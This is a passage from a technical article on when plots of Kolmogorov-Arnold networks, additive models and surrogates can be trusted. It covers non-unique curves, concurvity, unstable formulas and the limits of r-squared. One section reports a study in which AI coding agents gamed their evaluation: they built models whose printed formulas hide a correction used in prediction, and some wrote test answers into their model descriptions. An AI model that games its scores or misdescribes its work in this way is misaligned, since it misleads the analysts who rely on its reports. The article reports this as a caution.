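$$\psi_j\to a\,\psi_j\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad g(u)\to g(u/a).$$

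Setting $a=-1$ turns every inner curve upside down and reflects the outer curve from left to right. For the first worked example, $\exp(x_1^2-x_2)$, this gives the inner curves $-x_1^2$ and $x_2$ and the outer curve $\exp(-u)$. The inner curve for $x_2$ now rises, although the output still falls as $x_2$ grows.

One curve can also split into two. If two middle units of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) have the outer curve $g(u)=u$, the output depends only on the sum of their inner curves for each input. One unit could contain $x^3$ and the other zero, or one could contain $x^3+\sin(20x)$ and the other $-\sin(20x)$. Both versions add up to $x^3$, but in the second, each curve has waves that cancel in the sum.

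A unit with only one incoming curve can be split into inner and outer curves in even more ways, because $g(\psi(x))$ is a function of one input. For positive $x$, the function $x^2$ could come from squaring the inner curve $x$ or exponentiating the inner curve $2\log x$. Neither inner curve can be interpreted by itself, so the analyst should combine the inner and outer curves into one plot.

The latent functions in Zhang and Apley's level plots can be changed in a similar way. If $T$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function, we can replace the latent function $h_1$ with $T(h_1)$ and undo the change in the surface above it. In the harmonic wave, $h_1=x_4+h_2$, so the second plot is a plane with parallel slices. If we used $\exp(h_1)$ instead, the second plot would show $\exp(x_4)\exp(h_2)$, whose slices are not parallel. Both versions give the same output, so they have the same r-squared.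 Parallel slices in the first plot are reliable evidence of additivity because the scale of the output is fixed. In lower plots, the slope-ratio test of Udrescu and colleagues is safer, since stretching a latent axis doesn't change its result.

Projections can be ambiguous too. The identity for $xy$ as a difference of two parabolas works for any nonzero weights $a$ and $b$, so, for example,

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2=\tfrac1{12}(3x+y)^2-\tfrac1{12}(3x-y)^2.$$

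Every positive ratio $a/b$ gives a different pair, so there are infinitely many pairs. A reader who takes the weights as a measure of importance would conclude from the second pair that $x$ matters three times as much as $y$, although the product is symmetric in $x$ and $y$.

### When the curves are unique

The curves of an additive model are unique up to constants if the inputs can vary independently. Suppose $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$ for all values of both inputs. Then $f_1(x_1)-g_1(x_1)=g_2(x_2)-f_2(x_2)$. The left side doesn't depend on $x_2$ and the right side doesn't depend on $x_1$, so both are constant. Centering, which requires each curve to average zero, removes the constants.

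A similar argument works when the sum is inside an outer curve. If all the curves are smooth and their slopes are never zero, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f/\partial x_1}{\partial f/\partial x_2}=\frac{\psi_1'(x_1)}{\psi_2'(x_2)}.$$

The left side depends only on $f$. If other inner curves $\tilde\psi_1$ and $\tilde\psi_2$ give the same function, their slopes must therefore have the same ratio, which means that

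$$\frac{\tilde\psi_1'(x_1)}{\psi_1'(x_1)}=\frac{\tilde\psi_2'(x_2)}{\psi_2'(x_2)}.$$

Again, each side depends on a different input, so both equal some constant $a$. The new inner curves are the old ones multiplied by $a$, plus constants.

*On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (Liu, Chatzi and Lai, 2025) proves a more general version that doesn't require smooth curves. It requires at least two non-constant inner curves and an outer curve that always rises or always falls. If the analyst also centers the curves and fixes the total size of the inner ones, the decomposition is unique except for the sign.

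They also show that centering alone does not make the curves of a KAN unique. Centering removes the shifts, but the inner curves can still change scale or sign, and curves can still be split between units. They leave open when a network with several middle units has unique curves, and note that a proof would have to rule out linearly related inner sums. This condition would not be enough, because the product $xy$ can be built from infinitely many pairs of inner sums $ax+by$ and $ax-by$, and the two sums in each pair are not linearly related.

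Yang and colleagues cite a theorem by Yuan for sums of ridge functions. The parts are unique, apart from shifts, changes of scale and flips, if at most one curve is a straight line and at most one is a parabola. The straight line's projection must also be perpendicular to the others, and no projection can be a weighted sum of the rest. The theorem doesn't cover the product, which needs two parabolas.

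### Normalization and perpendicular projections

Normalization rules, such as giving every curve mean 0 and variance 1, remove the shifts and changes of scale. They don't reduce accuracy if the output weights can still adjust, because they only fix one way of writing the same function. But they don't determine the signs or which of the different pairs for $xy$ to use.

Yang and colleagues' requirement that projections be perpendicular does more. They prove that the model can then have several parabolas and still be unique, as long as the parabolas have different coefficients and there is at most one straight line. For the product, $ax+by$ and $ax-by$ are perpendicular only if $a$ and $b$ have the same size, which leaves only $x+y$ and $x-y$. However, parabolas with equal coefficients remain ambiguous. For example,

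$$x^2+y^2=\tfrac12(x+y)^2+\tfrac12(x-y)^2,$$

and any other perpendicular pair of directions works too.

The answer also depends on the units. If we record $x$ in centimeters instead of meters, its values are 100 times as large, and the perpendicular pair in the new units is $100x+y$ and $100x-y$ in the old ones. So the equal weights in $x+y$ come from the choice of units. Standardizing the inputs gives every analyst of the same data the same units, but the weights then depend on how widely each input varies in those data. Perpendicular projections are therefore a useful convention, but we can't use them to identify the "true" directions, and they can reduce accuracy, as in the earlier simulation of a sine multiplied by an exponential.

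### What a reader can rely on

The slopes, curvature and interactions of the whole function are the same in every exact decomposition, because they are derivatives of $f$. The rules for combining slopes and bends along paths therefore give the same answer each time. Both pairs of parabolas above, for example, give a mixed derivative of 1 for $xy$. The location of a maximum and the direction of an input's total effect don't change either.

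The shape, direction and size of a single hidden component can all change, so a scientist can't conclude from one fit that a hidden unit represents a particular physical quantity. This also affects pruning, since the usual program removes a KAN unit if its incoming or outgoing curves are all below a size threshold. Shrinking the incoming curves and stretching the outgoing ones to compensate could bring the incoming curves below that threshold without changing the function. A safer test is to remove the unit and measure how much the output changes.

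More data doesn't necessarily make the components converge. Liu, Chatzi and Lai study KANs fitted to data from a function of the same form. If the curves have two derivatives, the mean squared error of the best fit falls at least as fast as $n^{-0.8}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of cases. The exponent doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But as $n$ grows, the fits can keep alternating between $\psi$ and $-\psi$ even though the function converges.

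A reader who knows about the flips can easily correct for them. They cause more trouble when an analyst averages the curves from several fits, because a curve and its mirror image average to a flat line. Before averaging, the analyst should center and rescale the curves, then choose the signs so that, for example, the outer curve always rises.

A component's shape may even come from the random values that training started with. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes a KAN variant trained on three different amounts of handwritten-digit images, starting from the same random values each time. Several curves kept their main shape from before training, so that shape is not evidence about the images.

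### Different functions from the same data

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row of the data. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ then fit equally well, but at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ they predict 1, 0 and 0.5. Their slopes also differ, so even the readings that were safe for a single function can now depend on which function was fitted.

This is a simple case of concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of one-variable functions of the inputs, not all zero, that add up to a constant on every row. For example, if $h_1(x_1)=h_2(x_2)$ on every row, then

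$$f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)=\big[f_1(x_1)+\Delta\,h_1(x_1)\big]+\big[f_2(x_2)-\Delta\,h_2(x_2)\big]$$

for any number $\Delta$. The training error is the same for every $\Delta$, so the data can't determine the two curves.

Checking the inputs for correlation isn't enough. In one of Siems and colleagues' examples, $x_1$ is normally distributed and $x_2 = |x_1|$. Their correlation is zero, but a curve in $x_1$ can reproduce $x_2$ exactly.

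Exact concurvity is an extreme case, but approximate concurvity also causes problems. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that stronger dependence between two inputs amplifies the error in an estimated component. More data can help if the dependence arises by chance in a small sample, but not if one input is a function of the other.

An analyst who wants to explain an existing network can avoid part of this problem by varying the inputs independently and recording the network's outputs. The curves of an additive surrogate fitted to those outputs show how this network divides an effect between two similar inputs. But another network trained on the same data might divide it differently, so the curves don't show which division is correct.

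Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example where the choice of inputs changes the explanation. They generated seven related inputs and an outcome from equations that include

$$X_5=X_3^2+\text{noise},\qquad Y=2X_1^2+X_5^3+2\sin(X_6)+\text{noise}.$$

The noise in $X_5$ is small, so $X_3^6$ is a good substitute for $X_5^3$. They then trained additive models made of small neural networks on different sets of inputs, five times each:

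| Inputs | Typical test error | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| all seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| $X_1,X_5,X_6$ | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| $X_1,X_3,X_6$ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

The noise in $Y$ alone accounts for an error of 0.5. The errors of the two smaller models differ by only about 0.01, roughly as much as those of repeated runs of the same model. But one model attributes part of the outcome to $X_5$ and the other to $X_3$. Either predicts new cases of the same kind well enough. If somebody changed $X_5$ without changing $X_3$, only the model that contains $X_5$ would predict the effect.

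### Penalizing curves that overlap

Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training for correlation between the fitted curves. With $p$ inputs, it is

$$R=\frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),f_j(x_j)\big)\big|,$$

the average size of the correlation over all pairs. If all these correlations are exactly zero, the fitted curves can't cancel each other.

They trained additive networks on California housing data from 60 random starts, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for population and number of households largely canceled each other, so both inputs looked more important than they were. The penalty made both curves nearly flat and made the importance of each input vary less between runs. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other inputs, hardly changed. The penalty raised the typical test error from about 0.58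 to 0.64.

However, the penalty can make an arbitrary choice look like a finding. When Siems and colleagues gave a network two identical inputs, it used both without the penalty but mostly one with it, and which one depended on the random initialization. When the correlation was 0.9 instead, the network more often picked the input that really mattered, but not always. Similarly, in the housing data, latitude and longitude each had importance values that formed two clusters across the 60 runs with the penalty. A reader who saw only one run might conclude that one of the coordinates hardly matters.

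Another objection, from Zhang, Martinelli and John, is that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They tested the penalty on $\min(x_1,x_2)-0.1x_1-0.1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. A stronger penalty made the two fitted curves less correlated, but they remained nonlinearly related, so the two inputs' contributions were still hard to separate. The same thing happened in Siems and colleagues' example with $x_2=|x_1|$. The penalty reduced the correlation between the curves from 0.92 to about zero, but one curve was then roughly the absolute value of the other.

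### Unstable formulas

Turning a KAN's curves into formulas adds another source of disagreement. The standard method fits each curve separately, and several formulas may fit a curve almost equally well. For example, $x^2$ and $2-2\cos x$ never differ by more than about 0.005 between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so a slightly different training run could easily change which one the method picks. Outside that range, the two formulas can give very different values, such as 36 and 0.08 at $x=6$.

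Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, choose formulas by their effect on the whole network. Their program starts with the curve that matters most and replaces it with a candidate formula. It then retrains the entire network briefly, records the error on held-out data, and restores the original network before trying the next candidate. It keeps the formula with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. In their tests, each curve required 2,500 training steps, 100 for each of 25 candidates. A version that needs less computation learns during training which candidates are promising and tries only five.

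Tests of these methods used ten physics formulas and varied the network size, penalty strength, number of pruning rounds and random seed. The standard method could be unstable. On one formula, its mean squared error averaged about 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. Choosing formulas by whole-network error reduced the average to 0.74 and the standard deviation to 0.39.

Across different settings, a whole-network method had the lowest median test error on seven of the ten formulas, between 63 and 99.8 percent lower than the standard method's. In the best case, the median fell from 9.49 to 0.021. That comparison also changed how the network represents its curves, but with the original splines the median still fell to 0.033. On the other three formulas, the best method fitted each curve separately but used sums of bell-shaped bumps instead of splines.

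These results show that the whole-network method usually gives formulas that predict more reliably. Sovrano and colleagues mainly measured test error, inspected the formulas by eye, and left a numerical measure of agreement to future work, so the results don't show how often the method finds the same formula twice. The researchers also acknowledge that different formulas can be indistinguishable over a limited range, so choosing by error can't always identify the right one.

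### Comparing several fits

Since no penalty or normalization rule removes every ambiguity, Zhang, Martinelli and John recommend showing experts several good models instead of one. An expert may know, for example, that $X_5$ affects the outcome directly and $X_3$ doesn't, which is hard to tell by comparing two models with nearly equal errors.

Interactions need the same check. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ fit equally well, but only the product contains an interaction. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study this problem in time-series models in which one variable can multiply the effect of another. Before fitting, they estimate how many independent directions the data vary in. If there are too few, different sets of interactions can give the same results on all the data, and no fitting method can distinguish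 them. They also fit the model from two random seeds and compare the resulting interactions.

The Beijing air quality data varied in enough directions to recover interactions, and these were stable across seeds. The data on countries' development also varied in enough directions, but the interactions changed with the seed, so those from either fit are unreliable. The data on financial market volatility varied in too few directions to recover any interactions.

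Disagreement between fits is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because two runs of the same program share its biases, such as a tendency toward smooth curves, and can be wrong in the same way. Agreement between different methods is more convincing. Di Cecco fitted additive models to the California housing data in several ways, including neural networks and ensembles of small decision trees, and found that the methods that converged produced similar curves.

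## When do accurate-looking plots misdescribe the network?

A surrogate with an r-squared of 99.9 percent can still show an effect in the wrong direction. R-squared measures the average squared error in the output, so a high value doesn't rule out large errors in slope or in a small region. It also depends on which inputs the analyst tests, and many of those may be unlike anything in the network's training data. In some software, the displayed formula also leaves out part of the model.

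### What r-squared leaves out

The typical error of a surrogate, measured in standard deviations of the network's output, is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. When $r^2$ is 99.9 percent, the error is $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.032$, or about 3 percent of a standard deviation. Reducing it to 1 percent requires an $r^2$ of 99.99 percent.

The error can also sit in one place. If all of it falls on a share $p$ of the test points, the typical error there is

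$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{p}}$$

standard deviations. With an r-squared of 99.9 percent, that is 0.32 if the errors fall on 1 percent of the points, and a full standard deviation if they fall on 0.1 percent.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this kind of concentration in a network that separated two classes of points shaped like interlocking half-moons. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a separate surrogate around each one, consisting of a single S-shaped curve applied to a projection. On new inputs scattered around these points, the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 overall but 0.109 for inputs within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Only 4.3 percent of the test inputs were that close, so the poor fit there hardly affected the overall score.

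Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar drop for a network trained on the middle 80 percent of incomes in California housing data. A linear surrogate matched the network with an r-squared of about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Regional r-squared values need care, though, because each one divides the error by the variance of the outputs in that region. The same error gives a lower score where the outputs vary little, so it helps to report the error in the output's own units as well.

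A surrogate can also have a high R-squared and miss a small effect that matters. Suppose a yes-or-no input divides loan applicants into equal halves and shifts the network's score by 0.06 standard deviations, independently of everything else. The input accounts for $0.03^2=0.0009$ of the variance, so a surrogate that ignores it can still reach an R-squared of 99.91 percent. If the input is the applicant's sex, the bank needs to know about the effect.

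A better baseline makes the score more informative. Burger proposes dividing the surrogate's mean squared error by that of a reference model and subtracting the result from 1. If the reference always predicts the network's average output, the score is r-squared. A linear model is a better reference for an analyst who wants to interpret curvature. If a linear model explains 99.8 percent of the variance in the network's output and the surrogate explains 99.9 percent, the score is 0.5, because the surrogate captures only half of the variance the linear model missed.

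### Errors in slope

Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01. But the derivative of the added term is $10\cos(1000x)$, so the slope changes by up to 10, and the second derivative changes by up to 10,000. A close fit in value therefore does not limit the errors in slope or curvature.

A trained network is unlikely to contain such a fast wave, but slower ones also make plots misleading. Suppose the network computes $x+0.01\sin(150x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the surrogate is $x$. The surrogate's r-squared is about 99.94 percent. The surrogate always rises, but the network's slope is $1+1.5\cos(150x)$, so the network falls over about 27 percent of the range.

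The slope error does have a limit if both functions are smooth enough. Suppose they never differ by more than $\epsilon$, and the second derivative of their difference is never larger than $B$ in size. If their slopes differ by $s$ at some point, that gap needs a distance of at least $s/B$ to close. Over that distance, the difference between the functions changes by at least $s^2/(2B)$. It can't change by more than $2\epsilon$ in total, so unless the range of $x$ is too short for this argument,

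$$s\le 2\sqrt{\epsilon B}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, the slopes differ by at most 0.2 when $B=1$ and by at most 20 when $B=10{,}000$, as in the first example. A ReLU network generally has no such $B$, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

The plots are more reliable for changes over larger steps. If the surrogate is never off by more than $\epsilon$, any change it predicts between two points is off by at most $2\epsilon$. In the example with the slower wave, the network must rise overall across any step longer than 0.02, even though it falls in places along the way. The second difference $f(x+t)-2f(x)+f(x-t)$, which measures bending over a step of size $t$, is off by at most $4\epsilon$, like the four-corner difference. However, these bounds depend on the largest error, and r-squared reflects only the average squared error.

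In another of Burger's experiments, surrogates with nearly equal fidelity had different slopes. They approximated a random forest, an average of many decision trees, trained on US census records. Burger fitted linear surrogates around 250 people, then repeated this after shuffling some or all of the columns in each sample. The input with the largest coefficient changed in 16 to 20 percent of cases, while the mean squared error on nearby real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Some of this was sampling variation, since drawing a new sample without shuffling changed the top input in 8 percent of cases. The experiment can't show which slopes were right, because a forest's output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

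Similarly, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that an open language model used as a stand-in for a closed one can match the closed model's predictions even when parts of the input contribute different amounts in the two models.

### Inputs that never occur

Zhang and Apley consider their plots unreliable for models fitted to correlated observational data. The test r-squared can't reveal this problem because the training and test points both come from the full rectangle of input values, including regions with no observational data.

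Correlation between inputs can leave most of the rectangle empty. The two temperature inputs in the bicycle rental data, for example, have a correlation of 0.988. If two inputs with this correlation are normally distributed, an ellipse around the data fills only 12 percent of the smallest rectangle that contains it, compared with 79 percent for uncorrelated inputs. With three separate pairs like this, the data fill about 0.2 percent of the corresponding box.

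The surrogate may describe the network's output accurately in the part of the box that contains no data, but no training data constrained the network there, so the plots mostly show how it extrapolates. The fit can also be poor where the data are. If r-squared is 99.9 percent over the whole box and all the error lies in the 0.2 percent of the box that contains data, the typical error there is about 0.7 standard deviations of the network's output.

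*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives a physical example in which the inputs are measurements of an atmosphere's spectrum at neighboring wavelengths. The value at 4.3 micrometers is very high only if carbon dioxide dominates the atmosphere, and then the values at 4.2 and 4.4 are high too. Raising only the 4.3 value produces a spectrum that no real atmosphere could have, and the model's response to such spectra is unstable.

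### Sampling near the data

The alternative is to fit the surrogate only to realistic inputs. Adding random noise to real rows can produce unrealistic ones. When Burger added noise to five numerical inputs from the census data, 73 percent of the resulting rows were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative 75 percent of the time. Noise with the same correlations as the data did no better. In a separate test on two strongly correlated tumor measurements, however, it reduced the share of unusual rows from 66 to 12 percent.

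Resampling whole rows from a person's nearest neighbors produced no impossible rows. But it can only reproduce combinations already in the data, so it provides few distinct points for fitting a detailed surface. A generative model, which learns to produce new realistic rows, can supply more, but the analyst then has to check that model's validity too, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts how far a method may move the inputs, including in a modified version of ALE plots. It reports that this reduces or eliminates extrapolation.

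Realistic samples also make it harder to separate the effects of correlated inputs. Suppose a network computes $f=x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both inputs are standardized and normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$. Among real rows with a given $x_2$, the average output is $\rho x_2$, so a plot of these averages shows an effect that the network doesn't have. Tan and colleagues note that such plots recover the components of an additive function only if the inputs are independent. Partial dependence plots recover them even when the inputs are correlated, but they require evaluating the network on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Fitting all the curves jointly avoids this mistake, but concurvity can leave the individual curves poorly determined.

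The theory has a similar gap. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the terms of a functional ANOVA when the inputs are dependent. The result requires the data's density to be above some positive minimum everywhere in the rectangle, so it doesn't cover data with an empty corner.

Even so, realistic samples seem to help when describing the model on real cases. In the random forest experiment, Burger also tried the default sampler of LIME, a popular program for fitting local surrogates. A test for unusual rows flagged 36 percent of its samples, compared with 10 percent of real records. On real neighbors, surrogates fitted to these samples had 2.7 times the mean squared error of those fitted to resampled rows. The default sampler also differs in other ways, such as how widely it spreads its samples, so unrealistic combinations may not explain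 all of the extra error.

### Formulas with a hidden correction

All of these problems can arise even when the surrogate is presented as a surrogate. A reader is less likely to notice an error if the software presents a simple formula as the model but uses something else to make predictions.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) produced several models of this kind by automatic search. AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote a program that fits models to tables of data. Each version was scored on accuracy across 65 datasets and on readability, which was the share of questions about the fitted model that a language model could answer from the fitted model's printed description alone.

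One result, HingeEBM, first fits a sum of bent lines, then trains an ensemble of small decision trees to correct the errors. Its predictions use both parts, but it prints only the first, with each bent line flattened into a straight one. Singh and colleagues ran it on data from

$$y=2x_0+0.5x_1+s(x_2)+\text{noise},$$

where $s$ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above. The program printed

$$y=1.9688\,x_0+0.5194\,x_1+1.5351\,x_2-0.1190.$$

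According to this formula, raising $x_2$ from $-1$ to 0 adds 1.54 to the output, but the true increase is 0.3. Singh and colleagues describe the printed slope as an approximate average effect, but the average of the two slopes is 0.9. The program printed a number close to 1.5 because it adds up the slopes in a way that is exact only above the highest bend. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a standard linear method that HingeEBM doesn't use.

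More than once, the agents built a model whose predictions include a correction that its display omits. RidgeRFResid prints a linear formula but adds 60 percent of a hidden random forest's correction to the formula's output. HybridGAM similarly displays an additive model and adds 70 percent of the correction. Of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, eight had a display that the agents had designed separately from the predictor. This is unsurprising because the search rewarded accurate predictions and readable text, and a hidden correction improves accuracy without lengthening the text.

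These models were fitted to data rather than to an existing network, but an analyst could easily make the same mistake with a surrogate. For example, the analyst might report the r-squared of a full Kolmogorov-Arnold network but plot only its largest curves. The r-squared should be calculated using only the plotted curves.

A plot can leave out part of an input's effect but mark where it does so. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), each input can have several curves, and the values of other inputs determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the curves for temperature and year switch between 6 and 7 in the morning. Moving the hour across that point therefore changes the prediction by an extra 36 to 334 rentals, which the curve for the hour doesn't include. The plot marks the switch with a dotted line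 and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

### Fidelity and truth

A surrogate can match the network closely while the network is wrong about the world, as in the experiments of Tan and colleagues. Eshbaugh found a large gap between fidelity and accuracy on medical insurance costs, where a linear surrogate matched a network with an r-squared of 0.92 but matched the actual costs with only 0.67. The network reached 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on them reached 0.78. Someone who wanted to understand insurance costs would therefore have done better to fit a linear model to the data than to use the surrogate.

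This gap is suspiciously large, however. The best linear fit to the costs and the best linear fit to the network's outputs differ by exactly the best linear fit to the network's errors. Here, that difference would account for $0.78-0.67=0.11$ of the variance in costs, while all the network's errors account for 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's r-squared from 0.87 to 0.98, and training should have already made such an easy improvement. More likely, the surrogate wasn't the best linear fit, or the scores came from a small test set.

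A surrogate can also predict actual outcomes more accurately than the network it imitates. For the top tenth of incomes in the housing data, the typical error in predicting house values was 0.93 for the network and 0.84 for the linear surrogate. The network had not been trained on incomes that high, and the straight line happened to extrapolate better. But an analyst who has to explain the network's decisions should still count the difference between the surrogate's predictions and the network's as an error in the surrogate.

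### Checking the plots

The easiest check is to plot the residual, $f-\hat f$, against each input, projection and latent function, on both random points and real rows. A pattern in these plots shows where the surrogate fails. The analyst should also record the largest error, because the rule for steps depends on it. If a region contains a share $p$ of the inputs, a test sample of $n$ points misses it with probability about $e^{-np}$, so finding it with 95 percent probability takes about $3/p$ points. With 10,000 points, the smallest region the analyst can find with that probability contains about 0.03 percent of the inputs. To look for smaller regions, the analyst can run an optimizer from the worst test points to search for inputs with the largest possible error.

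If the residuals are small, the analyst next compares the slopes of the network and the surrogate for every input at many sampled points, and counts how often the signs differ. The analyst can leave out points where the network's slope is too small to matter. This comparison adds little computation because Zhang and Apley's ordering step already computes the network's gradients at many points. For interactions, the analyst compares mixed derivatives if the network is smooth and four-corner differences if it uses ReLU. If an effect must have a particular direction for legal or safety reasons, a sample isn't enough, and the analyst needs a formal certificate for the network itself.

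The analyst then refits the surrogate on realistic inputs and compares the new plots with the originals. If an effect changes direction or an interaction disappears, the original reading may have come from the empty part of the rectangle, and the analyst shouldn't report it as the network's behavior on real cases. Shading the parts of each plot that contain no data also helps.

In the last check, someone without access to the software uses only the plots the reader will see to predict the network's output for new inputs and how that output changes when one input changes. The analyst then compares these predictions with the network's actual results. This can expose hidden corrections, mislabeled axes and plots that are accurate but too hard to read. The questions have to be new. In the study by Singh and colleagues, some of the models had answers to the original 43 test questions written into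 their descriptions, and they did much worse on 157 new ones.

People often fail this check even when the plots are accurate. In the study of bicycle rentals, 25 participants answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54 percent right from sets of curves and 34 percent from a curve combined with heat maps. The researchers didn't vary the order of the two formats, so practice may have affected the comparison, but neither score is high. The 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning scored 65 and 31 percent.

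## How large a network can be read this way, and by whom?

The clearest readings so far come from models with about ten inputs and no more than about ten curves. Researchers have built much larger networks out of curves, including a small language model with 884,736 of them. Nobody can look at that many, so readers depend on summaries, such as a ranking of the inputs, which usually leave out the shape of each effect. People also make mistakes even when they have only a few plots to read.

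### Counting the plots

The number of plots depends on the number of inputs and the form of the surrogate, not directly on the size of the trained network. A network with a million constants may need just three surfaces if its function is simple. The table gives the counts for a network with one output. The last column is for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

| Form | Plots for $d$ inputs | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
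|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | $d$ curves | 10 | 784 |
| Level plots, single inputs | $d-1$ surfaces | 9 | 783 |
| Level plots, $p$ projections | $p-1$ surfaces | 3 if $p=4$ | 63 if $p=64$ |
| Sum of $K$ ridge functions | $K$ curves and $Kd$ weights | 5 curves, 50 weights if $K=5$ | 64 curves, 50,176 weights if $K=64$ |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network, $m$ middle units | $m(d+1)$ curves | 55 if $m=5$ | 50,240 if $m=64$ |

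The 55 curves, 50 inner and 5 outer, belong to a network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 units. The image network has 50,176 curves in its first layer. Looking at each of these for ten seconds would take about 139 hours.

### Why depth makes reading harder

The horizontal axis of a first-layer curve has a name and a unit, such as age in years, while that of a deeper curve is a sum of other curves. Even if the deeper curve is a straight line with slope 2, a reader learns nothing about the inputs until they know which inputs raise that sum by 1. The sum's zero point and scale are also arbitrary.

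To compute one prediction from the 55-curve network by hand, a reader must look up 50 heights, add them in five groups of ten, look up five more heights and add those. Each input has five paths to the output. Another layer of five units would increase the total from 55 curves to 80, but would multiply the paths per input by five, from 5 to 25.

In level plots each input has only one path to the output, but that path can be long. With ten inputs, the last two affect the output through nine plots. If a reader overestimates every slope by 10 percent, the product is $1.1^9\approx2.36$ times the true value, although its direction is still right.

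A reader can sometimes name what a hidden axis represents. The first projection in the borehole example was a pressure difference, and the latent function in the harmonic wave was an angle. But both examples had known formulas, and a trained network doesn't come with one.

### Knots, digits and fractures

Phan and colleagues applied their projected additive networks, which are sums of ridge functions, to three problems. Each output has its own curve for each projection, so the number of curves is the number of projections times the number of outputs.

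For the knots described earlier, with 17 inputs and 14 possible answers, the model with 8 projections has 112 curves. Phan and colleagues ranked the inputs by the average size of their projection weights. In all ten training runs, the top two were geometric measurements, the real part of the meridional translation and the longitudinal translation. Earlier studies had already found these two inputs important. Without the top input, accuracy fell from 93.6 to 30.9 percent, while removing the bottom three made no measurable difference. With only the top three, accuracy was 78.1 percent.

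They also trained a version that predicts a single number, which needs only one curve per projection. After pruning, one run used three inputs and two curves. A formula fitted to those curves, with 34 constants, was a useful approximation, but it was only 81.4 percent accurate, compared with 94.7 percent for an ordinary network. A much simpler formula by an earlier team, mostly from Google DeepMind, multiplies the top two inputs and divides the product by twice the squared size of the meridional translation. It was 74.5 percent accurate on the same test data, and a mathematician would probably learn more from it than from the formula with 34 constants.

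On the handwritten digits, a model with 8 projections and 80 curves was 94.7 percent accurate, and one with 64 projections and 640 curves was 98.1 percent accurate. Ordinary networks reached between 96.1 and 97.1 percent, and a plain additive model with 7,840 curves reached 93.0 percent. The 64-projection model was still 98.0 percent accurate with only the 400 most important pixels, and 94.0 percent with 200. People can recognize the digits from the remaining pixels. Removing pixels shows which ones the model needs, but to see how it tells a 4 from a 9, a reader still has to combine 128 curves, 64 for each digit.

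The third problem was the fracture of boron carbide, a brittle ceramic. The inputs were the strain, the amount of damage and how localized the damage was, and the outputs were the energy stored in the material and the energy used in cracking. The data were 96 points from one simulated experiment. Phan and colleagues chose a network with 8 projections and replaced its curves with polynomials that had 112 constants in all. The mean squared error was $2.25\times10^{-5}$, compared with an average of $7.05\times10^{-5}$ for ordinary networks. This comparison favors the polynomials, because they came from the network that performed best on validation data out of 60 that were trained. The test points also lay along the same simulated path as the training points, so the test required only interpolation.

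The fracture model is accurate but hard to read, even though it has only three inputs. Its first projection is

$$z_1=203.741\,(\text{strain})+1.87\,(\text{damage})-3.048\,(\text{localization}),$$

which has no obvious physical meaning, and there are seven more. A plain additive model has only six curves here, all with named axes. Its average error was $1.12\times10^{-4}$, slightly lower than the $1.34\times10^{-4}$ for the projected networks with 8 projections. An analyst should therefore try the plain additive model first.

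### Recombining curves in particle physics

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Functional anatomy of Pythia–Herwig differences with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, kept the number of curves to eight. Physicists use the programs Pythia and Herwig to simulate particle collisions, and their results differ somewhat. Chattopadhyay started both from the same 11,086 collisions and trained networks to tell which program had produced each result. The inputs were four measurements of each of the two strongest jets (narrow sprays of particles): the number of particles, mass, width and how evenly the particles share the momentum.

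The network connects each input directly to the output with one curve, so it is an additive model. Its accuracy measure is the chance that it gives a random Herwig event a higher score than a random Pythia event, where 0.5 is guessing. Chattopadhyay compared it with a deeper network of 36 curves at three stages of the simulation:

| Stage | 8 curves | 36 curves |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing particles radiate further particles | 0.9787 | 0.9924 |
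| These particles also form composite particles | 0.5933 | 0.5941 |
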